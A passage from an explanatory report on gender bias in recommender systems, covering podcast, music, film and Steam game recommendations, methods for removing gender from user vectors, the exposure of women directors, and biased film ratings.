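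### Personalisation and stereotyping

*The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* (Krause, Göritz and Gratz, 2025) distinguishes two standards for treating women and men equally. Equal opportunity requires a recommender to work equally well for both groups, while demographic parity requires it to recommend similar things to both. The lower accuracy in the Last.fm tests violates equal opportunity. The podcast associations would violate demographic parity if they carried over into the final lists, but forcing parity on people with different tastes could make recommendations less accurate for everyone.

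A recommendation is easiest to defend when it is based on what a person has played. If a woman follows four true crime podcasts, recommending a fifth uses her own choices, even though many other women make the same ones. Recommending one because she ticked "female" on a form relies on other women's choices instead. In the earlier hypothetical, where 30% of women and 10% of men follow true crime, this would be right for 30% of new female users, compared with 20% of new users in general. That is an improvement for a system with no listening history to use, but the recommendation would still be wrong for 70% of the women.

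The mistakes mainly affect people whose tastes differ from the average for their gender. They should become rarer as the system learns what someone plays, provided it gives that history more weight than the gender entered on the form. A company could test this by changing only the gender field on established accounts and checking whether the recommendations change. If a woman who has played football podcasts for years is recommended fewer of them than a man with the same history, the system is stereotyping her.

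This test would miss the subtler harm that Beattie and colleagues identify, in which recommendations push people towards gendered habits they would not otherwise have taken up. Listening histories cannot show whether this has happened, because they already include the effects of past recommendations. *Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Algorithms*, a dissertation on the same kind of bias, explores how retraining can reinforce it and create a feedback loop. A service could look for such a loop by recommending some podcasts to randomly chosen users. If women made up 60% of those who kept listening after a random recommendation, but 80% of those the system normally recommended the podcast to, the system would be exaggerating a real difference.

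Users do not necessarily prefer recommendations with gender bias removed. Krause and colleagues showed 800 people recommendations for adult education courses, half from a system with gender bias and half from one adjusted to remove it. Women rated the biased recommendations significantly higher, while men had no preference. Participants were slightly more accepting of the adjusted lists if gender bias had been explained to them first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

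People may be worse off with recommendations they like, especially in education, where a narrower set of courses can lead to a narrower set of jobs. The stakes are lower for a true crime podcast, so the case for following people's preferences is stronger in entertainment. But women were the majority in this experiment's data and a minority in the Last.fm data, so the result may not carry over to music.

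### Removing gender from user vectors

Deleting the gender field leaves the association in place, so some researchers try to remove the association from the vectors. The most direct way is to subtract the part of each vector that lies along the gender direction. In the two-number example, this turns Ana's (1, 4), Chloe's (2, 3), Ben's (3, 2) and Dev's (4, 1) all into (2.5, 2.5). This removes the information about gender, but also the information the system needs to tell true crime fans from sports fans.

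Real vectors have many more numbers, so removing the gender direction loses less information, but a classifier may still find gender in what remains. Beattie and colleagues cite earlier research showing that removing this direction from word vectors was a superficial fix. The direction can still be useful for a narrower purpose. *Beyond Genre* (2025) applied the idea to singers instead of listeners. Subtracting a "male vocals" direction from a model's representation of hip-hop steadily reduced men's dominance in the top half of a ranking of hip-hop tracks.

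Recent work on listeners mostly treats the problem as one of privacy, in which an attacker obtains users' vectors and tries to guess their gender. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, describe three main defences:

- adding random noise to the data or the vectors, which can make recommendations less useful;
- adjusting the vectors after training to bring women's and men's closer together, which can noticeably reduce accuracy because the original listening data no longer guide the model;
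- adversarial training, in which the recommender learns to predict choices while a second model tries to guess gender from its vectors, and the recommender is penalised when the guesses succeed. This uses the listening data, but the training is often unstable.

RAID tries to avoid these drawbacks by moving both groups' vectors towards a common distribution during training, with a constraint to protect recommendation quality. It updates the common distribution only at intervals, which is meant to make training more stable.

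Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, instead adjust vectors after training and can remove several traits at once, such as gender and age. They minimise mutual information, which measures how much a vector reveals about gender:

I(vector; gender) = average of log [p(vector, gender) ÷ (p(vector) × p(gender))]

Here p is probability. If the vector and gender are unrelated, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and an attacker can do no better than guess from the overall proportions of women and men. Yu and colleagues cannot calculate this quantity exactly for a real recommender, so they reduce an estimate of it. They also limit how far each vector can move, because a vector that moves too far no longer describes the person's taste.

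Researchers usually test whether gender has been removed by training a new classifier to predict it from the altered vectors. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024), which used adversarial training on Last.fm and film data, counts removal as complete when the classifier's accuracy, averaged over women and men, falls to about 50%. The averaging matters on Last.fm because most users are men, so a classifier that always guessed "man" would usually be right. An accuracy of 50% shows only that this classifier failed, and a stronger one might succeed.

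These methods normally need to know users' gender in order to hide it, but many people never state theirs. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) tests a method that doesn't need gender labels on Last.fm and film data, using the labels only in the final test. For comparison, it also tests older methods that require labels, giving them clusters of users' vectors instead. This substitute works only as well as the clusters match gender. If they mostly separate metal fans from pop fans, the older methods will erase differences in musical taste and may leave much of the gender information untouched.

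Removing gender does not always reduce accuracy. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) reports that a method called FUDLR had the lowest gender bias and the highest accuracy of those compared on film data, when the prompts did not state users' gender. An earlier study had found a similar improvement in both, which surprised Krause and colleagues because adding a fairness requirement should normally lower the best achievable accuracy. Such a requirement can help, for example, by stopping a model from relying on patterns in the training data that don't hold for new choices.

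Hiding gender in a listener's vector does not guarantee that women will get recommendations as good as men's. The vector may still describe a woman's taste poorly if it is based on a short history, and the system may still have too little data on the songs she would like. Anyone using these methods to make recommendations fairer would have to report accuracy separately for women and men, as Melchiorre and colleagues did, because average accuracy could stay the same while accuracy for the smaller group falls.

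## Film recommendation and the idea of men's and women's films

Many people think of romances as women's films and war films as men's. A recommender trained on viewing habits will learn any real difference in taste, much as Spotify's podcast vectors captured the difference between true crime and sports listeners. Whether it then exaggerates the difference depends partly on how large the difference was.

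### Beliefs about taste and actual taste

In two surveys from 2017, psychologists in Germany separately measured beliefs about men's and women's film tastes and people's own tastes. They asked 150 young adults, most of them students, whether women or men preferred each of 17 genres. They then asked another 160 how much they themselves liked each genre, on a scale from 0 to 10. Half of each group were women.

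The first group stereotyped 15 of the genres, ten as men's and five as women's. In the second group, men's and women's tastes differed significantly for 11 genres, with men rating nine of them higher and women two. The table gives the sizes of these effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. Positive numbers indicate a lean towards men, and "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant.

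| Genre | Stereotype | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 1.88 | 1.44 |
| War | 2.38 | 1.14 |
| Action | 1.85 | 0.91 |
| Erotic | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Adventure | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Western | 1.98 | 0.69 |
| Horror | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Fantasy | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Mystery | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.52 |
| Thriller | 0.55 | 0.41 (n.s.) |
| Animation | −0.37 | 0.24 (n.s.) |
| Comedy | −0.39 | 0.17 (n.s.) |
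| History | 0.45 | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| Heimat (sentimental German films of rural life) | −0.91 | −0.13 (n.s.) |
| Crime | 0.09 (n.s.) | −0.20 (n.s.) |
| Drama | −1.66 | −0.50 |
| Romance | −2.74 | −1.20 |

Some of these differences are large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would like romance more than a randomly chosen man about 80% of the time. For drama, the figure is only 64%, so guessing that the woman likes drama more would be wrong more than a third of the time.

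The researchers counted six genres where the stereotypes were wrong. People thought women preferred animation, comedy and Heimat films, and that men preferred history films and thrillers, but the second survey found no significant difference for any of these. People also thought mystery was neutral, but men liked it more. The thriller barely counts as an error, because men did like thrillers more, and the difference missed only the strict threshold the researchers had set to account for running so many tests.

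The researchers also concluded that people overestimated the gap for ten genres, but the two columns are not on the same scale. The stereotype figure is the average distance from "equally preferred" divided by the spread of people's beliefs, so it grows when people agree. If nearly everyone had said that women liked romance very slightly more, the figure would have been very large. The surveys are good evidence that most stereotypes are right about whether men or women like a genre more, but they don't show that people exaggerate the difference.

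Men also gave higher ratings in general, averaging 5.67 across all genres, compared with 4.77 for women. This matters because a recommender has to choose between films for one person, rather than compare how much different people like films. The 17 differences average 0.36 standard deviations. When this average is subtracted from each genre's difference, mystery and fantasy lean only slightly towards men, by about 0.16, while crime, which had looked neutral, leans towards women by 0.56. Comedy and animation then also lean slightly towards women, which matches the stereotype.

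### Guessing gender from film ratings

Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, tested whether such patterns are strong enough to reveal a user's gender. They first surveyed 630 people, 401 of them men, recruited through social media and email. Although they call the results stereotypes, they asked people about their own tastes, not about what women or men like.

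Roy and colleagues used the answers on 21 genres together to predict each person's gender. A strong liking for action, adventure, comedy, crime, horror or war films pointed to a man, and a strong liking for animation, drama, family films or romance pointed to a woman. Action had the largest odds ratio for men, at 5.4. This means that if two people answered alike on every other genre, but one loves action and the other does not like it at all, the first person's odds of being a man are 5.4 times the second's. If the second is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the first has an 84% chance of being a man. Roy and colleagues misread the ratio as men enjoying action 5.4 times as much as women. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 14.2.

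This list of men's and women's genres differs from the German one. Science fiction had the largest gap in Germany but no significant effect here, perhaps because people who love it also tend to love action, which the model already accounted for. Comedy was associated with men here but showed no significant difference in Germany. A company labelling its catalogue by gender would therefore get different labels depending on whom it asked and how it analysed the answers.

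Roy and colleagues then used two public datasets. MovieLens 1M has a million ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that releases data for research. Yahoo!Movie has about 207,000 ratings by 7,637 users. For each user, the researchers counted the rated films that belonged to the men's genres and those that belonged to the women's. They trained two classifiers to predict gender from the ratings alone, and then from the ratings plus these two counts. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence, and the other was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin.

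| Dataset | Men among users | Logistic regression, ratings only | With genre counts | Support vector machine, ratings only | With genre counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 72% | 80% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Yahoo!Movie | 71% | 75% | 78% | 76% | 78% |

Film ratings reveal gender fairly well. In a preliminary test on MovieLens, logistic regression on ratings alone correctly identified 79% of the men and 81% of the women. Guessing "man" every time would be right for 72% of the users but would misidentify every woman, and the researchers had weighted the training so that mistakes about women counted for more. The genre counts added little, since most of what the stereotypes could contribute was already in the ratings. On MovieLens, the gain was no larger than the usual variation between rounds of testing.

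Roy and colleagues also report that the tastes of 74.5% of MovieLens users and 72.5% of Yahoo users fit the stereotype. They counted a man as an exception if he had rated more films in the women's genres than in the men's, and a woman if she had done the reverse. This measure makes tastes look more stereotyped than they are. If every user had rated more films in the men's genres, all the men would fit the stereotype and none of the women would, but the result would still be 72% for MovieLens and 71% for Yahoo. This is plausible because the men's list has six genres, including comedy, and the women's has four. The MovieLens figure would also be the same if 90% of men but only 35% of women fit the stereotype. A fairer test would compare each person's share of romance or action with the average for all users, and report women and men separately.

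### Equally accurate lists with different genres

Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025), in *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness*, argue that researchers who compare only the accuracy of recommendations for women and men can miss differences in the genres recommended. On a small MovieLens dataset, they found that four algorithms were about equally precise for women and men but recommended more romance to women and more action to men.

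Suppose a service recommends ten films each to a typical woman and a typical man, and each person watches three. Precision is 30% for both, so comparing their accuracy shows no bias. The genres could still be as follows.

| Genre | Woman's list | Man's list | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Drama | 4 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Action | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |

Kheya and colleagues call a genre's share of the recommendations its category coverage. A film with two genres counts as half a film in each. They average the shares over all women and over all men, then add up the absolute differences to get what they call a gender balance score:

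score = |women's romance share − men's romance share| + |women's drama share − men's drama share| + …

Here the score is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. It is 0 when the two groups' average shares are identical and 2 when the groups get no genres in common. Half the score is the proportion of places in one list that would have to change genre to match the other, here 0.4, or four films in ten.

Other versions of the score account for each film's position in the list. In one, a film in first place counts ten times as much as a film in tenth place, so two lists with the same genres in a different order can still have a gap.

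To reduce the gap, the researchers added it to the error that the recommender tries to minimise in training:

total error = α × genre gap + (1 − α) × recommendation error

With this penalty, a change that slightly improves predictions but recommends many more action films to men can raise the total error, so the model learns to avoid it. A higher α gives more weight to recommending genres equally to men and women, and less to accuracy. The researchers kept α at 0.6 or below so that the penalty would not outweigh the main task.

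The results below are for MovieLens 1M, with lists of 50 films. NeuMF combines matrix factorisation with a neural network, and VAE-CF is the same kind of network as the MultiVAE used in the Last.fm tests.

| Algorithm | Genre gap | With penalty | Accuracy (nDCG) | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.178 | 0.116 | 0.152 | 0.116 |
| VAE-CF | 0.255 | 0.223 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
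| NeuMF | 0.310 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.136 |

The penalty's effect on accuracy depended heavily on the algorithm. NeuMF's gap was equivalent to almost eight films in each list of 50, and the penalty cut it to about four. Its nDCG rose slightly, but the share of people who got at least one correct film fell from 91% to 83%. Matrix factorisation lost 24% of its nDCG, and its gap narrowed by only 35%.

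The score has a weakness as a measure of bias because it treats identical lists as ideal. A recommender that showed everyone the same 50 films would score 0. An algorithm that relied on similar users had a gap of only 0.020, but its nDCG was about an eighth of that of ordinary matrix factorisation. If women on MovieLens do watch more romance than men, a system that matched each person's history exactly would still have a gap. Calculating the same score for people's past viewing would show how much of the gap the recommender added.

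The penalty also uses group averages, so it can fail to help the people whom stereotyping harms most. If men who love romance got none, and other men got twice as much as they wanted, the average for men could still match the average for women. Kheya and colleagues worry about this kind of viewer, a man who enjoys some romance but gradually stops seeing it in his recommendations. Their results do not show whether this happens, because they compared single sets of lists and did not retrain the system on what people chose from them.

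Recommended genres still need checking even when gender is hidden from the model. The researchers also tested a method that uses adversarial training to remove gender from users' vectors. On MovieLens 1M, it was less accurate than ordinary matrix factorisation and had a wider genre gap (0.259 compared with 0.178).

### Women directors

The evidence is less reassuring for women who make films than it was for music. *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and Marras, 2020; peer-reviewed journal version, 2021) added directors' gender to a MovieLens dataset of ten million ratings. *A Cost-Sensitive Meta-Learning Strategy for Fair Provider Exposure in Recommendation* (Boratto, Cerniglia and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, did the same kind of analysis on MovieLens 1M. The table shows women directors' share at each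 stage.

| Stage | MovieLens 10M (2020 study) | MovieLens 1M (2024 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Films in the catalogue | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Users' ratings | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Exposure in the top ten recommendations | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Exposure after the remedy | 5.8% | 6.0% |

Users rated films by women less often than films by men, and the recommender showed films by women even less than those ratings warranted. Relative to users' past ratings, the bias disparity was −28% in the larger dataset and −61% in the smaller one. On Last.fm, by contrast, ALS recommended women in almost exact proportion to past listening.

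Popularity bias is one likely reason, because in MovieLens 1M the average film by a woman had a little over half as many ratings as the average film by a man.

The 2024 study points to the way the algorithm learns as another cause. Both teams used pairwise training, in which the model is repeatedly given a user, a film the user has rated and a film the user hasn't, and learns to score the rated film higher. The rated films come from users' histories, where women directed few of the films, while the unrated films come from the whole catalogue, where women's share is larger. In MovieLens 1M, women had directed 3.4% of the rated films in these comparisons and 6.4% of the unrated ones, so the model was trained to score their films lower almost twice as often as higher.

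The remedy was to make each film by a man twice as likely as each film by a woman to be picked for the losing side. This reduced women's share of that side to 3.2%, close to their share of the winning side, and raised their exposure in the top ten from 1.4% to 6.0%. Their exposure in the top twenty reached only 3.9%, so the correction was incomplete further down the list.

The researchers report no loss of accuracy, with an nDCG of 0.07 before and after. But they rounded to two decimal places, so a fall from just under 0.075 to 0.065, or about 13%, would not show. They also trained the model for only ten passes through the data, whereas the 2020 team trained theirs until it stopped improving. A model that is not fully trained may rely more on popularity, which could explain part of the very low starting figure of 1.4%.

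To increase women's exposure, the 2020 team first copied some of the existing ratings of women's films, so that those films appeared more often in the model's training data. This raised women's exposure from 2.8% to 5.2%. The team then added a penalty for giving women's films less than their catalogue share of the predicted scores, which raised exposure to 5.8%. In the fuller tests, copying ratings lowered nDCG, a measure of recommendation quality, from 0.034 to 0.030, but adding the penalty raised it to 0.038, so giving women more exposure need not make recommendations worse.

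Both remedies aim only to match women's share of the catalogue, which is a modest goal. At a share of 6%, many users would still get lists of ten films directed entirely by men. The film collections are also old, and women directed 13% of the top 250 American films in 2025. A streaming service that commissions its own films can change its catalogue as well as its ranking.

Neither dataset can show what current services do. Ramond's *Mitigating Director Gender Bias in Movie Recommender Systems* describes a 2023–24 student project on the same problem and notes that the effects of the shortage of women directors on recommenders "are not widely researched". The project aimed to compare several algorithms and similarity measures, which would help show whether the losses on MovieLens occur only with pairwise training.

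### Biased ratings of films led by women

All these systems treat ratings or viewing as evidence of taste. Ratings are unreliable evidence if some people mark a film down because a woman leads it, or without having seen it.

*Bad Apples on Rotten Tomatoes* (Aguiar, 2026) classified films on the review site as male or female by their casts and compared the gap in scores between professional critics and ordinary users. Since 2019, the site has had verified reviews, which people can post only if they prove that they watched the film. Aguiar (2025) reported that verified reviewers showed no gender bias relative to critics, while unverified reviewers disproportionately marked down films led by women.

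A few ratings from people who haven't seen a film can noticeably lower its average. If 100 viewers give a film an average of 7.5 out of 10, and ten people who haven't seen it each give it 1, the average drops to 6.9. A recommender that uses average ratings would then rank the film lower for everyone, including people who would love it.

Verification may not be the whole explanation, however. People who choose to watch a film led by a woman probably like such films more than people who stay away, so verified reviewers are more favourable to them as well as more honest. The comparison also depends on critics being neutral, and they may not be. According to Scimex's *When a movie is led by female actors* (2025), Jad Doughman and Wael Khreich used an AI system to look for sexist language in 17,165 professional reviews. They found 149% more hostile sexism and 44% more patronising sexism in reviews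 of films with mostly female casts. If critics are biased too, users who agree with them are not necessarily fair.

Some of the gap in the language study may come from how critics write about romances, because hostile sexism was highest in reviews of that genre and films with mostly female casts may more often belong to it. Comparing reviews of romances with female and male leads would help to separate the effect of genre from that of gender. The result matters for recommenders that use the text of reviews to describe films, since they could learn the critics' attitudes along with the plot.

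*Leading Ladies, Lagging Ratings* (Litina, Mavropoulos and Zanaj, 2025) compares audience ratings with jury awards, using films from 1998 to 2008 listed on IMDb. In the main analysis of more than 5,000 films, audience ratings were lower when a woman had the first leading role, and lower still when women had the first two. But films with two female leads were more likely to win awards. The researchers interpret this contrast as discrimination by audiences, especially men, who cast about 5.5 times as many votes as women.

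But they measure audience ratings by the number of people who gave a film at least 8 out of 10. If a film has 100,000 voters and 40% of them rate it that highly, it gets 40,000 such votes. A film with 50,000 voters, 60% of whom rate it that highly, gets only 30,000, so it counts as worse rated even though its viewers liked it more. The researchers list the numbers of male and female voters among their controls, which should reduce this problem, but an average score would have avoided it.

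Their evidence about men is also hard to interpret. They report a positive interaction between the number of female leads and the ratio of male to female voters, and take it to mean that men make the penalty worse. But a positive interaction would normally mean that the penalty was smaller where men made up more of the voters.

Litina and colleagues' comparison of directors and producers is more informative, because audiences notice the two jobs to different degrees. Films directed by women had lower ratings, while films with female producers had higher ones. The researchers argue that viewers seldom know who produced a film, so they cannot mark it down because the producer is a woman. This pattern is consistent with prejudice, but directors and producers may also work on different kinds of films, and bigger films may have more producers and so a better chance of including a woman.

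Maryland Today describes an experiment by the management researchers Waguespack and Stroube, who used ChatGPT to invent 20 film plots. They assigned male or female leads at random, so differences in the films' quality or genre could not explain the results. They then asked 800 people how much they expected to like the films and how eager they were to see them. People were less eager to see the films with female leads.

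Even so, the experiment measured people's interest in a film rather than their opinion of it after watching. A recommender would ordinarily respect a preference for stories about men, even if its effect on women's careers is regrettable. A rating is biased if a viewer scores a film lower than an identical one with a male lead, and a rating from someone who hasn't seen the film provides no evidence about it. A service can discard ratings from people who never played the film without affecting the preferences of those who watched it.

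False ratings are probably less of a problem on MovieLens than on Rotten Tomatoes, because people rate films on MovieLens partly to get recommendations, and false ratings would make those recommendations worse. A service that learns from viewing instead of ratings avoids false scores, but it would record reluctance to watch women on screen as a lack of interest in the film, and so show the film to fewer people.

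A service could test how much a film's promotional picture affects who watches it by showing the female lead to some randomly chosen users and the male lead to others. If fewer people started the film after seeing the woman, but those who did were just as likely to finish it, the low number of plays would be a poor guide to how much people would enjoy it.

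## Game recommendation on Steam and other stores

Researchers can study gender in film recommendation because MovieLens has released data that includes users' gender. Outsiders have no similar data for Steam, the largest store for PC games, and most of what they know about its recommendations comes from Valve, which runs the store. Valve's guides for developers do not list gender among the inputs to these recommendations. Gender could still affect what players see, through other players' habits and how people label games.

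### What Steam's recommendations draw on

According to *Visibility on Steam*, a guide for developers in the Steamworks Documentation, Steam chooses the games in the most prominent display on its front page for each customer, based on the games they own and play, the games their friends play, and current top sellers. Developers cannot pay for a place there. Review scores barely matter as long as at least 40% of reviews are positive. Valve shows a game to more people when it sells well and is played a lot, which creates a feedback loop. Valve partly offsets this with a queue of new releases that prioritises the games with the fewest views.

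Tags are short labels such as "Cute", "Zombies" or "Resource Management". Developers, players and Steam's moderators can add them, and Steam uses a game's top 20 to find similar games. According to Steamworks Documentation's *Steam Tags*, some of Steam's algorithms give rare tags more weight, so two games that share "Party-Based RPG" match more strongly than two that share "Action".

Steam's Interactive Recommender is a separate tool that does not rely on tags. Valve introduced it as an experiment in July 2019 and trained it on billions of play sessions, according to PC Gamer's *Steam's new 'Interactive Recommender' uses machine learning, not tags or reviews*. KitGuru quotes Valve's description of the principle behind it, which matches collaborative filtering. Valve made the tool a regular part of the store in March 2020.

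### The 2019 changes

In *A Hybrid Recommender System for Steam Games*, Gong, Ye and Stefanidis describe a test of Steam's earlier recommendations by an analyst, Erik Johnson, who spent two months recording what the store recommended to him and looked at all 672 games. Johnson concluded that Steam relied too much on popular and recent games, and was surprised to find no collaborative filtering.

Users made similar complaints. When Valve investigated, it found a bug that gave too much weight to the list of top-rated games, which rarely changes. Valve was also measuring popularity over too short a period, which made some games' visibility unpredictable. It corrected both problems and tested the new version on 5% of customers for a few weeks before releasing it to everyone in September 2019. MCV's *Changes to Steam's algorithms will see 'less bias' towards popular games* reports that these customers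 clicked on recommendations at a 15% higher rate. The number of different games they visited through the "Recommended For You" section rose by 75%, and the average number of visits per game rose by 48%.

These figures are hard to interpret. If the two groups were the same size, 75% more games with 48% more visits each would mean about 2.6 times as many visits in total (1.75 × 1.48), far more than a 15% higher click rate can explain. Steam may also have shown the test group more recommendations, and more visits would reach more distinct games even if the selection were no more varied. The 75% also measures aggregate diversity, across the whole group, so it doesn't show that any one player saw a wider range.

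Some small developers reported that Steam was showing their games less than before. Valve acknowledged that the "More Like This" section now favoured released games over upcoming ones. For 20% of users, it tested a correction that drew from a randomised pool of related games. In PC Gamer's *Valve makes more changes to Steam's Discovery update to address visibility complaints*, the developer Thomas Altenburger says games that were already doing well seemed to gain, while others had almost vanished. Valve's published results did not cover developers' gender, so they can't show whether women's games gained or lost.

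### Steam in 2026

Valve has since personalised more of the store. The Personal Calendar, which lists new and upcoming games for each user, began as an experiment in October 2025 and reached the home page in June 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Steam finally found a way to recommend new games*, it uses a user's wishlist and the tags of games they usually play. Garbutt (2026), in *Steam Just Rolled Out a Major New Discovery Feature*, instead names playing time and players with similar profiles, so the calendar may combine all four. Valve says it worked hard to avoid trapping people in a bubble of similar games, but Garbutt gives no measurements to support this.

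Valve also plans to personalise the Discounts & Events section in early 2027, replacing slots that its staff and partners now fill by hand. In tests, customers saw ten times as many games there in a day, according to Gamereactor's *Steam's Discounts & Events Page Is Getting Personalized* (2026). If that figure counts games across all customers, each customer could still see a narrower selection than before.

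These changes make the store rely less on best-sellers and more on what similar players do. That should help obscure games, but it also gives differences between women's and men's habits more chance to affect the results.

### A new player's first purchase

Suppose a new player with no friends on Steam buys a single game. In the Entertainment Software Association's survey, 46% of players were women, and 23% of the women and 50% of the men regularly played shooters. Assume that buying this game says nothing about a person's interest in shooters except through gender. The chance that the player likes shooters is then

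(women's share of the game's players × 23%) + (men's share × 50%)

About 55% of regular puzzle game players were women, so the result for a typical puzzle game is 35%. The table compares this with other information a store might have.

| What the store knows about the player | Chance of playing shooters |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% |
| Bought a typical puzzle game | 35% |
| Bought a game whose players are 90% women | 26% |
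| Is a woman | 23% |

Buying one puzzle game hardly changes the estimated chance that someone plays shooters, while buying a game with a very uneven gender split changes it almost as much as a gender label would. A collaborative filter would reach these figures by counting how many of each game's other players also play shooters. The mistakes would mostly affect men who buy the second game, half of whom play shooters, and women who like both that game and shooters.

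Even a small change can matter when the store ranks its games. If 36% of both women and men play strategy games, a shooter would rank above a strategy game for an unknown player but below it for someone who has bought the puzzle game. If the page has room for only one of them, the person who bought the puzzle game would not see the shooter.

Tags can also introduce gender bias into recommendations. Two farming games might play almost identically, but one has pastel art and the other has realistic tractors. If the first is tagged "Cute" and "Relaxing" and the second "Realistic" and "Resource Management", Steam will match them with different games. A woman who bought the pastel game for its economic simulation might then see more pastel games and fewer business simulations. Marketing can have the same effect by attracting women to one game and men to the other, which the collaborative filter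 then treats as a difference in taste.

Once the player adds friends, their games also influence her recommendations. If most of her friends are men who play shooters, this could offset the other two effects.

### Stereotypes about game genres

A store could instead guess a player's tastes directly from gender. *Of Time Gals and Mega Men* (Lange, Wühr and Schwarz, 2021) provides evidence on how well that would work. The researchers used the same design as the German film surveys. They asked 484 people, 203 of them women, to rate from 1 to 5 how much they liked to play each of 17 genres. Another 226 people guessed whether women or men preferred each genre. The last two columns below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers indicate a lean towards men.

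| Genre | Women's average rating | Men's average rating | Actual difference | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First- and third-person shooters | 1.99 | 3.61 | 1.27 | 2.17 |
| Western | 1.69 | 2.64 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Shoot 'em ups | 1.62 | 2.50 | 0.77 | 2.07 |
| Strategy | 2.84 | 3.76 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| Adventure | 3.50 | 4.13 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Open-world | 2.60 | 3.25 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Sports | 2.24 | 2.72 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
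| Role-playing | 3.27 | 3.67 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Erotic | 1.37 | 1.54 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Beat 'em ups | 2.11 | 2.27 | 0.13 | 1.79 |
| Platformers | 3.70 | 3.21 | −0.38 | 0.39 |
| Puzzle | 3.16 | 2.62 | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Casual | 3.25 | 2.59 | −0.57 | −0.19 |
| Simulation | 3.48 | 2.68 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| Educational | 2.54 | 1.83 | −0.62 | −0.73 |
| Quiz | 3.36 | 2.46 | −0.74 | −0.55 |
| Music and dance | 2.69 | 1.79 | −0.74 | −0.95 |

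The stereotypes matched the direction of the actual gender difference for every genre except platformers, such as *Super Mario*, which people thought men preferred. Lange and colleagues also conclude that people overestimated most of the differences, by 0.60 standard deviations on average. As in the film surveys, though, the two columns use different scales. The exaggeration is clearest for beat 'em ups. Women and men rated these fighting games almost equally, but the average guess was 4.03 on a scale where 3 meant "equally preferred" and 5 meant "exclusively preferred by men".

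For a store, how highly women rate a genre matters more than how their preferences differ from men's. Women's favourite genre was platformers, which a store that followed the stereotype would promote to men. Adventure and role-playing games do lean towards men, and puzzle games towards women, but women rated both adventure and role-playing games above puzzle games. A store that relied on these accurate differences could still offer women puzzle games ahead of adventure games, which they liked more on average.

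Genre names are also ambiguous. The survey's examples of simulation games were *The Sims* and *SimCity*, but Lange and colleagues note that the term also covers combat simulations, which probably appeal more to men. The participants were volunteers recruited through social media, and their average age was about 24, so the exact ratings may not hold for other players.

Taste in games predicts gender about as well as taste in films does. Using only the 17 ratings, a statistical formula correctly identified 84% of the women and 86% of the men. Lange and colleagues don't report testing the formula on new people, for whom it would probably have been less accurate.

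The men also played 11.9 hours a week on average, compared with 4.9 for the women. In a store with equal numbers of each, men would account for 71% of the hours, so a system trained on raw playing time would learn mostly from men. According to *steam labs recommender*, a programmer's guide to Steam's Interactive Recommender, the tool uses "normalized playtime". If that means Valve divides each person's hours by their own total, heavy players would not count for more.

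### The lack of direct tests

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether Steam recommends different games to women and men, or gives one group worse recommendations. The same seems true of chatbots that recommend games. It is less clear whether anyone has tested console stores, app stores, the gaming platform Roblox or Amazon's data on game purchases.

The main obstacle to studying gender bias on Steam is the lack of data on players' gender. Gong and colleagues used a typical public dataset of 11,350 users and 5,155 games. It records purchases and playing time, and the researchers added prices, release dates and genres, but it doesn't include gender. Newer data of this kind became harder to collect in 2018, when Valve let users hide their game lists and playing times. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Steam overhauls privacy settings, locking SteamSpy out* reports that the change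 cut off SteamSpy, a site that had estimated games' sales by scanning public profiles.

Researchers could guess players' gender from the games they own, but the results would be circular. If researchers label people who play shooters as men, those players will get more shooter recommendations under almost any system.

### The children's products study

In *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess*, Raj and Ekstrand (2022) tested two American retailers, Amazon and Target, for gender stereotyping without using customer data. They typed the names of toys that earlier research and campaigns had described as stereotypically for boys or for girls into each site's search engine, and counted how often the suggested searches added "boy" or "girl". On both sites, the additions matched the stereotypes more often than chance would explain.

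They then ran three searches for each toy, such as "dolls for kids", "dolls for girls" and "dolls for boys", and measured how much the neutral results overlapped with each of the others:

similarity = products in both lists ÷ different products in the two lists combined

Two lists of 20 products with five in common contain 35 different products, so they would score 5 ÷ 35, or 0.14. On Amazon, the neutral results for military toys scored 0.21 when compared with the boys' results and 0.04 when compared with the girls', so the search engine treated military toys as boys' toys.

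Raj and Ekstrand report that, of the 20 toys leaning most towards boys and the 20 leaning most towards girls, 97% matched the stereotype on Amazon and 72% on Target. The Amazon figure is probably too high. It seems to leave out a neutral toy, while the Target figure includes neutral toys as mismatches, and three of the Amazon labels conflict with the study's own toy list. Correcting for both problems gives 35 matches out of 40, or 88%. Target's result is still striking because the company had stopped sorting toys by gender.

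The study covers searches and leaves recommendations for future work. Sellers often put "for girls" in product titles, so a search engine can return gendered results just by matching the words in a query, whereas a recommender has no query to match.

### A test for game stores

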